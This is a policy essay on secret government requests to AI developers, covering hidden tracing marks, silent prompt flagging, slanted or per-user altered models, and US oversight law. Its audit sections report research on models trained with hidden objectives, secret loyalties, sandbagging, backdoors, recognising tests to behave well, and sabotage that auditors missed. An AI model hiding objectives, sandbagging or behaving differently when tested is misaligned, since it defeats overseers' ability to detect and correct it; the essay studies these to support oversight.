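Critics object to the political content of the rules more than to the secrecy. The Global Network Initiative lists overbroad censorship mandates among the government measures that harm human rights, and a ban on "harming the nation's image" is so broad that it could cover an accurate report of a massacre. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested using accounts set to New York, all kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives.

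The government's concern about false information is also hard to reconcile with filters that delete true answers and a model that described a Nobel laureate as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu point out that this censorship is difficult to notice. Users can see when a website is unavailable, but they may have no reason to doubt a chatbot's polite reply about an unfamiliar name.

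## What a secret request to an AI developer could ask for, and who could detect it

People in China know that the state restricts what chatbots may tell them, but users would have no such warning if a government made a secret request to a developer elsewhere. The five requests below are possibilities. Nobody has shown that a government secretly made any of the first four to an AI developer, and only the fifth closely resembles something in the public record, the Pentagon's proposal to OpenAI. Each has a precedent in another technology or in a contract. The estimates of which staff would have to know about each request are rough guesses.

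### Marks on answers and flags on prompts

A government that wanted to trace leaks or forgeries could ask an AI developer to add a mark to each answer that identifies the account that received it, much as printer dots identify the printer that produced a page. Google has openly marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, but that mark is meant to show that AI wrote the text, not who asked for it.

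A mark in plain text has to be statistical, which makes it less precise than a serial number. Suppose an investigator can look up, for each account, a set of words that makes up 50% of ordinary text but 60% of that account's answers. In a 400-word text, chance alone would give about 200 words from the set, with a standard deviation of 10. The marked account would give about 240, which is four standard deviations higher and would happen by chance about once in 30,000 times. But an investigator who compared a leaked text with a billion accounts would also match about 30,000 innocent ones. The text would have to be about 900 words long to reduce the false matches to about one.

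Users would probably not notice a hidden mark in the wording that identifies their account. A tester could ask the same questions thousands of times from two accounts and compare the wording, which might reveal a crude mark. Cryptographers have designed marks that, in theory, nobody without the key can detect. The engineers who run the last stage of the product would have to know about the mark, and so would whoever matches marks to accounts.

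The second request would be to silently log or flag certain prompts, much as the NSA used a watch list to pick out certain people's telegrams. Developers already use classifiers to catch dangerous requests, so complying could mean adding one more category and sending the results to an agency. A narrow flag for people planning a mass poisoning might save lives. But if 500 million people use a chatbot in a week and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, the agency gets the conversations of 50,000 people who did nothing suspicious.

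The flag doesn't change the model's answer, so chatting with the model would not reveal it. European data protection law lets people ask a company what data it holds about them, but governments can restrict that right on national security grounds. The few people who run the classifier and the logs may be the only ones who know about the flag.

### A slanted model, or a special copy for one person

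The third request is for a hidden behaviour that favours the requesting government. The model might answer almost every question normally but play down that government's abuses, or steer foreign officials towards its suppliers. Like Dual EC, the model would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know the secret.

If the requested behaviour is trained into the model's weights, the people who prepare the training data, run the training and test the results could all discover it. That might be dozens of people, unless the company kept the work to a small group. Changing the system prompt would involve fewer people, but users regularly get chatbots to reveal their system prompts. Users might also notice a slant in the answers, but as with Chinese chatbots, they couldn't tell whether it came from an official's order, the company's caution or biased training data.

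The fourth request would affect only one person. An AI developer could route a suspect's account to an altered model, such as one that asked more questions about the suspect's plans. Similarly, an American manufacturer reportedly agreed to put a back door into one foreign target's hardware.

If a government asked a developer to alter the answers one suspect receives, everyone else would get the normal model, so public tests would find nothing. The suspect could compare answers with a friend's, but a difference wouldn't prove tampering, because chatbots vary their answers and companies often try out new versions on some of their users. Outsiders would find this request very hard to detect, though not quite as hard as silent logging, because the target receives the altered answers. It might also be one of the easiest requests to defend if a judge approved it, because, like a wiretap, it would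 affect only one suspect.

### Fewer refusals for officials

The fifth request is for a version of the model that refuses a government customer less often, like the "minimal refusal rates" in the Pentagon's proposal. The customer knows about the change, but the public doesn't, including people whom officials might use the model to watch or target. A tester with only the public version can't examine the government's version. The contract would be better evidence than any test, and many people at the company would probably have seen it, including safety researchers, lawyers and the sales team.

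| Request | Part that changes | Staff who would have to know | What users could notice | What an outside tester could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing mark | Output marks | A few engineers, and whoever reads the marks | Probably nothing | A crude mark, by comparing accounts |
| Silent logging or flagging | Classifier and logs | A few people who run them | Nothing | Nothing without access to the servers |
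| Hidden behaviour favouring the requester | Weights or system prompt | Possibly dozens in training and testing | A slant with no clear cause | Sometimes the behaviour, rarely who asked for it |
| Altered model for one user | Routing, plus a changed copy | A few people who make the copy and direct the account to it | The target might see odd answers | Nothing, unless the target helps |
| Fewer refusals for an official customer | Weights, classifiers or system prompt of a separate version | Dozens, including lawyers and sales staff | Nothing in the public version | Nothing without access to that version |

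### What auditors find when they look for a hidden objective

Audits of a model can help most with the third request. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

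That was a good result, but it concerned one model, and the teams knew they were in an auditing exercise. Auditors without inside access also did badly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

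The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another AI model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

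One of the hidden behaviours resembled special treatment of a single user. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

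*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested something closer to a government's hidden request: models that favoured a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Five standard questioning techniques never detected the loyalty when auditors didn't know who the politician was, even if they knew the circumstances. When auditors knew the name, the best technique detected it 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others.

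An auditor could work through a list of suspects instead. Testing 200 politicians in 50 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive even for a moderately broad list, so auditors would have to start with the most likely suspects.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how worrying 100 conversations from each training set looked. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating came from that part. When the share was about 3%, one of the three worst-rated conversations did. These numbers are small, and the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past such a check. Even one alarming example gives an auditor something to investigate, but outsiders almost never see a commercial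 developer's training data.

### What the weights add

Investigators who have a model's weights can use some newer methods without knowing what the hidden behaviour is. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity differs most. The copy has learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so large differences suggest where to investigate.

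The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way. In a test on the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the method placed groups related to political censorship much nearer the top than chance would, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random one scores 0.16. The method also ranked groups related to planted backdoors better than chance, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the hidden triggers. An auditor who doesn't include prompts on the right subject may see nothing unusual.

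Other scanners also do well on test models. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. It detected every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate. An adjustment removed both false alarms. An outsider testing a commercial model might get the same kind of false alarm, because its training settings are usually secret.

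Detection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training of certain models can give them a backdoor that no practical test will find, even if the tester has the weights. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when a model learns a backdoor only from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and enough examples of the trigger can work out what activates the backdoor.

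Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from behaviours that researchers deliberately planted, usually through a short round of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that work on these also work on behaviours that arise naturally. A change made at a government's secret request would also be deliberate, so in that respect the experiments are fairly relevant. But a developer could make the change during the main training instead, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more diffuse behaviour might be harder to find than the kind they planted.

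### When a model recognises the test

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, although the cars polluted heavily on the road. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested raises the same problem, whether or not anyone intended this. A clean result then shows how the model behaves when it recognises a test, but it may behave differently with its users.

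Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a hidden loyalty, and that an audit catches 60% of those and never flags a clean model. A model that passes then has about a 4% chance of having a hidden loyalty. If half of the loyal models that the audit would have caught recognise the test and behave well, the audit catches only 30%. The chance for a model that passes is then about 7%, not far below the 10% before the audit.

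Making a test more realistic should help, but it isn't easy. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured how realistic automated audits looked and how often the model seemed to notice it was being tested. In one experiment with Grok as the auditor and a DeepSeek model as the subject, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average realism score from 7.8 to 7.4.

A company could also recognise the tester. If an outside auditor uses an account that the developer set up for the audit, the auditor cannot confirm from the answers that other accounts get the same model.

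### What inspecting the weights can't show

A model's weights contain no record of who sent a prompt, which model the service chose or how long the company kept the conversation. Even if an inspector established that the weights contain no hidden loyalty, the company could still be flagging users' prompts on another server. Inspecting the weights also wouldn't reveal a separate classifier that blocks answers after the model has written them. Of the five requests, the first two and the routing part of the fourth could leave the weights unchanged.

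Publishing the weights would still help. Many independent groups could examine the same file, keep old versions and see what changed in a new one. They could also compare the downloaded model's answers with those from the company's service, as outsiders can with some Chinese chatbots. A difference would justify asking questions, though a system prompt or an ordinary safety filter could cause it. Publishing also carries a serious risk, because criminals could remove the safeguards from a dangerous model and use it without supervision.

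A signed build is a version of a piece of software with a cryptographic signature that shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers for AI features, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running a published version. A developer that did this for its whole service would find it much harder to add secret logging or give one person a different model.

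But the seal doesn't show that the software is harmless. Juniper distributed firewall software containing a constant that an intruder had changed, so a valid Juniper signature would not have warned anyone. Somebody has to read the published software to check for harmful changes, and users have to trust the device that checks the seal.

Outside auditors could detect more if they were allowed to see the running servers, the routing rules, the classifiers' categories and the list of everyone who receives logs. They would also need to repeat the audit, because the company could change any of these the next day.

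Full access does not guarantee detection either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave auditors complete records of research projects, some of which contained sabotage. The auditors missed 114 of 155 chances (74%) to identify a particular act of sabotage, and their final suspicions hardly distinguished the sabotaged projects from the honest ones. An inspector searching a large company's systems for one secret change would have far more to read, though a request to alter a product might leave clearer traces, such as an unexplained payment or a project that only a few people can access.

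### Nvidia and the difficulty of proving a negative

Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models, has faced this kind of suspicion. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. Officials cited calls in the US Congress for tracking technology in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors and published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

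Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia's H20 chip has a backdoor, but it is hard to see how Nvidia could prove that it doesn't. Even if Chinese engineers took a chip apart and found nothing, the next batch might differ or a software update might add a backdoor. Still, the engineers have a chip to examine, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has nothing comparable.

American lawmakers had given the officials a reason to ask. Two months earlier, eight members of the House of Representatives had introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. The bill would require companies to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Congress debated this capability request in public, but a Chinese customer might reasonably wonder whether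 American officials had also made others in private.

The bill's supporters have good reason to want checks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

One proposed way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after six milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most three each way, so the chip is within about 600 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away but not closer. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites an engineer's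 estimate that such checks could identify the country a chip is in, which is much less precise than an exact address.

The bill would not necessarily require this method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists visits to data centres and certifications by American companies that control the chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism of this kind, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Legis1.

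Opponents argue that any location check gives attackers another way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that such a check could endanger the systems that depend on the chips. Supporters respond in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches, but the clause they quote only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". A company could still add one voluntarily or at an official's private request.

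The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him they could implement the requirements, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account shows how differently a company's staff and its trade association can describe the same capability, but it doesn't suggest that Nvidia has hidden anything in its chips.

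In July 2026, senators prepared to add three measures restricting China's access to chips, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that members of his committee want in the defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

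Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for Commerce Department audits, IANS reported in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Customers know about this tool, so it isn't a backdoor. But it will probably make Nvidia's denial harder to believe in China, because the company now openly helps the American government check where some of its chips are.

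### What developers promise about their models

AI developers also make public promises that outsiders can't fully verify. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 version, OpenAI committed to being open about significant further changes to how consumer products such as ChatGPT behave, including changes it makes through system messages or because of local laws. A secret slant in favour of a government would break that promise, but silent logging might not, since it doesn't change how the model behaves.

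In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. That would cover some government instructions. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also makes specialised models that don't fully fit it.

Neither commitment would stop a company from obeying a secret legal order, and a gag order could prevent OpenAI from being as open as it promised. Claude's instruction to refuse is also limited protection against Anthropic, which could train a later version differently. Written principles may be more useful to the staff, because an engineer whose manager asks for an unexplained change to a model can point to a published document and ask how the change fits with it.

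## Who can check such requests: legislatures, courts, inspectors and whistleblowers

An engineer who suspects that a government is behind an unexplained change to a model can ask a manager, but the manager may have agreed to the change. Outside the company, congressional committees, inspectors general and judges can demand documents that people testing a chatbot will never see. But they have to know about a request first, and they may never hear about an informal one.

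### What intelligence agencies must tell Congress

SHAMROCK, the telegram-copying programme, ran for almost thirty years before Congress began to require reports on secret operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* describes a 1974 amendment on CIA covert actions, a 1980 act that covered the intelligence agencies more generally, and a 1991 act that extended the reporting duty to the president. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, but agencies don't need the committees' approval to start them.

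The duty appears to cover voluntary help from a company if an intelligence agency is behind it. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* includes activities "carried out for or on behalf of" an agency and makes no exception for companies that cooperate freely. If the NSA asked a developer to flag certain prompts and pass them on, the committees should hear about it. They can also demand the legal basis for the request, a right Congress made explicit in 2010.

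However, the law barely defines "intelligence activities", so an agency could treat an informal request to a developer as too minor to report. A Commerce Department official who wants a stricter classifier, or a Pentagon buyer who wants fewer refusals, is probably not carrying out an intelligence activity. Other committees oversee those departments, but no general law requires officials to tell them about informal requests. The duty to inform the intelligence committees is also subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Another clause states that the law does not authorise agencies to withhold information on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure, so each side in a dispute could cite a clause in its favour.

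Stricter rules apply to covert action, which means influencing conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Suppose the CIA wanted a chatbot to steer foreign users towards a particular candidate. The president would have to approve a written finding, which must state whether any third party outside the government and its contractors will take part. A developer with a government contract might count as a contractor and so go unmentioned. The president normally sends the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit it to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion, so a hidden slant would be very hard to justify in a product that Americans also use.

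Lawmakers who learn of a secret programme may be unable to do much about it. The White House briefed only a few members of Congress, including Senator Jay Rockefeller, on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In a handwritten letter to the vice president in July 2003, Rockefeller said he could neither fully evaluate nor endorse the programme because secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He put a copy of the letter in a safe and released it only after the press had exposed the programme. Congress can cut off a programme's funding, but a senator in Rockefeller's position would have to persuade colleagues to vote for that without telling them the reason.

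The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the public record. A member who disclosed a capability request this way would probably lose access to secret information permanently.

### Inspectors general and a one-member oversight board

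Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, an internal investigator who can read the agency's files and subpoena documents from companies. These offices uncovered much of what the public knows about informal arrangements with telephone companies, including the "sneak peeks" that FBI agents took at call records. But Congress had required both of the main investigations by law, and the one into the NSA's surveillance began years after a newspaper had revealed the surveillance. An inspector general who has heard nothing about a request is unlikely to find it, because a request made by phone may leave no trace in the files.

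Inspectors general can recommend that an agency withdraw a request but can't order it to. They can publish what they find once the agency has removed anything classified. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense can stop some of their investigations on national security grounds, but must explain this to Congress. Inspectors general also have little job security. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

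Trump also fired three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) that month. Congress set up this independent agency after the September 11 attacks to review counterterrorism programmes, and gave it five seats. Beth Williams, a Republican, is now the only member. Travis LeBlanc, one of those fired, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business.

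The board's staff still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024, but their independence is disputed. In April 2026 a staff report praised Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, and Senator Ron Wyden told readers not to fall for it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Williams had written an article urging Congress to renew the law. But a later staff report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity", a criticism that a captured agency would be unlikely to publish.

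LeBlanc and another fired member sued to get their seats back. An appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). On 29 June 2026, the justices held by six votes to three that a president may remove members of independent commissions at will (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). The fired members now have little chance of winning. The decision also weakens any plan for a new watchdog, since a president whose officials had made a secret request could dismiss the commissioners investigating it.

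Even with all its seats filled, the board might never examine a request to an AI developer. Its remit is counterterrorism, so a request for a tracing mark to catch leakers or forgers could fall outside it.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Judges can order officials to stop, which the board and the inspectors general cannot. Most of the relevant American case law concerns jawboning, or informal pressure by officials on private parties, and it starts with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors to tell them which titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its power to recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though no one had banned a book, because people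 "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

For decades, lower courts disagreed about how much pressure officials could put on companies. Some asked whether the official had meant to coerce, while others required a threat strong enough to overwhelm the company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), New York's financial regulator had allegedly pressed banks and insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reads this as a categorical rule that officials may not use threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, even if the company ignores them. Officials may still criticise a company, give it information and make requests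 of it.

The NRA's victory did not get it damages from the regulator. An appeals court later decided that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

A month after *Vullo*, the court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five people said the Biden administration had pushed social media companies to remove posts, including some about the pandemic. The justices dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. They held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The companies had their own rules about such posts,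 so each plaintiff needed evidence that official pressure had caused the removal of that plaintiff's posts. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show that the pressure was likely to continue.

In April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found evidence in *Rosado v. Bondi* linking platforms' decisions to government pressure, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs had lacked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) quotes much of the ruling. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group that shared sightings of immigration officers in Chicago, and another plaintiff made an app for videos of them. Facebook had removed only five of the group's thousands of posts and comments, and had told Rosado that these didn't count against it. Apple had reviewed and approved the app. Both companies reversed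 themselves immediately after the government contacted them, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security publicly took credit. The judge held that the plaintiffs had standing and that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment.

The case depended heavily on the officials' boasting. If they had contacted Facebook without saying so publicly, Rosado would have had only a short notice about community standards and a suspicion that the government was involved.

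### Who could sue over a secret

Secret surveillance is also hard to challenge in court, because the people whose messages are intercepted don't know it. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge Section 702, because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages.

The company that receives a request knows about it, and under *Murthy* it does not have to prove that it gave in. But Lakier points out that companies in this position rarely sue, because officials can investigate them, audit them or block their mergers. The NRA, not the insurers, brought the *Vullo* case, and it could make some of its allegations only because a confidential source had helped it. Anthropic is an exception, because it sued the Pentagon in two courts after a very public quarrel.

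For an AI developer, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| What happened | Who could probably sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Officials threaten a developer | The developer | It may fear retaliation |
| The developer gives in and blocks someone's work | The person it blocked | Proving that officials caused it |
| The developer gives in and adds a slant | Perhaps only the developer | It has already given in |
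| The developer flags prompts for the police, who charge a user | The user, as a defendant | Learning that the flag exists |
| The developer agrees willingly and nobody notices | Perhaps nobody | No coercion, and no injury that anyone can prove |

Adding a slant differs from blocking content because, as Lakier notes, it is hard to say whose speech the government has suppressed when it gets a company to promote something. For example, a chatbot that slightly overpraises a government's policy doesn't silence anyone in particular.

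A criminal defendant has a better chance in court. Under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, a company that searches a customer's messages on the government's behalf can count as the government's agent. A judge might then exclude the evidence if the police should have had a warrant. But if the police used the flag only as a tip and later obtained the same conversations with an ordinary warrant, the defence might never learn about the flag.

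Courts can do least when a company agrees willingly. An official who politely asks a developer to put a hidden serial number in its images has not threatened anyone, and a developer that agrees has made its own product decision. The printer makers' arrangement might well have been legal on these terms. There are sound reasons to let officials ask, since the government sometimes knows about a danger that a company doesn't, and a rule against asking would also stop it from reporting a flaw in a model's safeguards. But this means courts may be unable to review a voluntary arrangement that affects hundreds of millions of people. Users might be able to sue the company for deceiving them, especially in state courts, which aren't bound by the federal rules on standing, but they would first have to find out about the arrangement.

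### What an employee may reveal

When a company willingly agrees to a government request, its employees are often the only people who can reveal it. Mark Klein had already retired from AT&T when he exposed Room 641A, the NSA's surveillance room there, so he had less to lose than someone who still works at an AI company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The law is poorly suited to secret government requests. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it would leave out many engineers who work on logging or output marks. It also concerns catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A hidden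 tracing mark or a slanted answer would fall far below that threshold. The definition also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

California's older, general whistleblower law may be more useful, because it protects any employee who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal. For example, a secret change that contradicted the company's published promises might count as deceiving consumers.

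Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would let AI workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. A worker whose company retaliated could get the job back, with double the lost pay. The bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from speaking up, and 22 groups have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and it had not moved by June 2026, when Legisletter's *S. 1792* was last updated.

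None of these laws gives anyone permission to publish classified information. An engineer with a security clearance can take a complaint to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees, and federal law forbids reprisals for this, including against contractors' staff. Telling a journalist can be a crime. (The European Union's whistleblower directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.)

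The official route can be very slow. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had restricted the sharing of intelligence for political purposes. Her office denied wrongdoing. By law, a credible urgent complaint should reach Congress in about three weeks, but the Gang of Eight first saw this one on 2 February 2026, according to a letter from two senior Democrats that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published. Chris Fox, the inspector general who eventually sent it, blamed the complexity of the classified material, the October government shutdown and his arrival in the job that month, as the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'* reports. The shutdown and his arrival came too late to explain the delay from May to September. Fox had been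 an aide in Gabbard's office before he took the post, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026).

The least formal requests may be the safest to expose. If an official asks an engineer to change a model without any paperwork, and the engineer has no security clearance, there is probably no gag order and perhaps nothing properly classified. The engineer would mainly risk being fired or sued over a nondisclosure agreement, and a better whistleblower law could remove much of that risk.

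### Public logs and delayed disclosure

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. According to Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, the bill would let people sue federal agencies and employees who coerce, or try to coerce, social media companies, broadcasters or AI providers into adding, altering or removing speech, including AI-generated speech. They could win damages even if the company had ignored the pressure. Because damages compensate for past harm, a plaintiff seeking them wouldn't have to show that the pressure will continue, as plaintiffs had to in *Murthy*.

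The bill would also make agencies log certain communications with these companies. Congress would see the full log, and the public would see summaries of it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *JAWBONE One Pager* (2026). A log would give someone like Rosado evidence even if no official publicly took credit for a request. It could reveal a request to slant a chatbot's answers, but it might omit a request to secretly record users' prompts, because that doesn't concern speech the model generates.

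The best objection is that a log could harm useful work. An official who has found a way to get nerve agent instructions from a chatbot should call the developer at once, and even a vague public summary might tell others where to look. Officials might also call less often if they expected a lawsuit over their wording. The bill partly addresses this with exceptions for law enforcement, but officials could easily describe a secret capability request as law enforcement too. A 2023 House bill that Lakier describes offers a partial solution. It would have required officials with a valid security or law enforcement reason for getting speech removed to report the details to congressional committees instead.

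Another possibility is to keep a request secret for a fixed period and then publish it. This fits the government's argument for secrecy, since the need is usually greatest while an investigation is under way. But some methods stay useful for decades, and publishing the details of a tracing mark after five years could ruin it. The government can also miss the deadline. By late November 2026, the surveillance court's March ruling on Section 702 was 72 days overdue for release (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for its release while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law. A deadline would work better if secrecy ended automatically unless a judge extended it.

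### Counting requests, auditing companies and keeping records

Developers could add capability requests to their transparency reports, sorted by the part of the product they concern, such as logging, refusals or output marks. The numbers would be tiny, so the government could object, as it did to Twitter's exact figures, that disclosing even one new request would tip off its targets. Publishing one combined total per category for all large developers could address this objection. The public would learn that officials had made, say, four logging requests in a year, but not which chatbots had changed. The totals would still miss any request that a company chose not to count.

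Security-cleared auditors could examine both the requests and the running systems. They could confirm to the public that a company had received no improper request, or tell Congress that it had. But access to a model's weights and servers would make them attractive targets for foreign spies. The government also decides who gets a clearance and what each person needs to know, so it could shut auditors out as it did Twitter's lawyers. Court-appointed auditors would be somewhat harder for an agency to exclude. Britain goes further by having a judge approve a technical capability notice before the company receives it, though this doesn't cover informal requests.

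The Global Network Initiative would have companies do more of the checking. It recommends that they assess whether each government intervention is lawful, necessary and proportionate, push back when it isn't, and disclose interventions "where feasible". They should also keep records, give the board oversight and decide in advance how to respond to unwritten requests. All of this is voluntary, however, and a company that welcomes a request can decide that disclosure isn't feasible. Strict rules could also slow the response to a real emergency, although a company could act immediately and write the record the next day.

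Keeping records is the most modest of these proposals and perhaps the easiest to adopt. A rule could require a written request, a named official and a note to the board before anyone changes a product for a government. This would leave records for a court or an inspector to find, though it would not by itself inform the public. It would also give employees a simple reason to refuse an official who does not want to put a request in writing.
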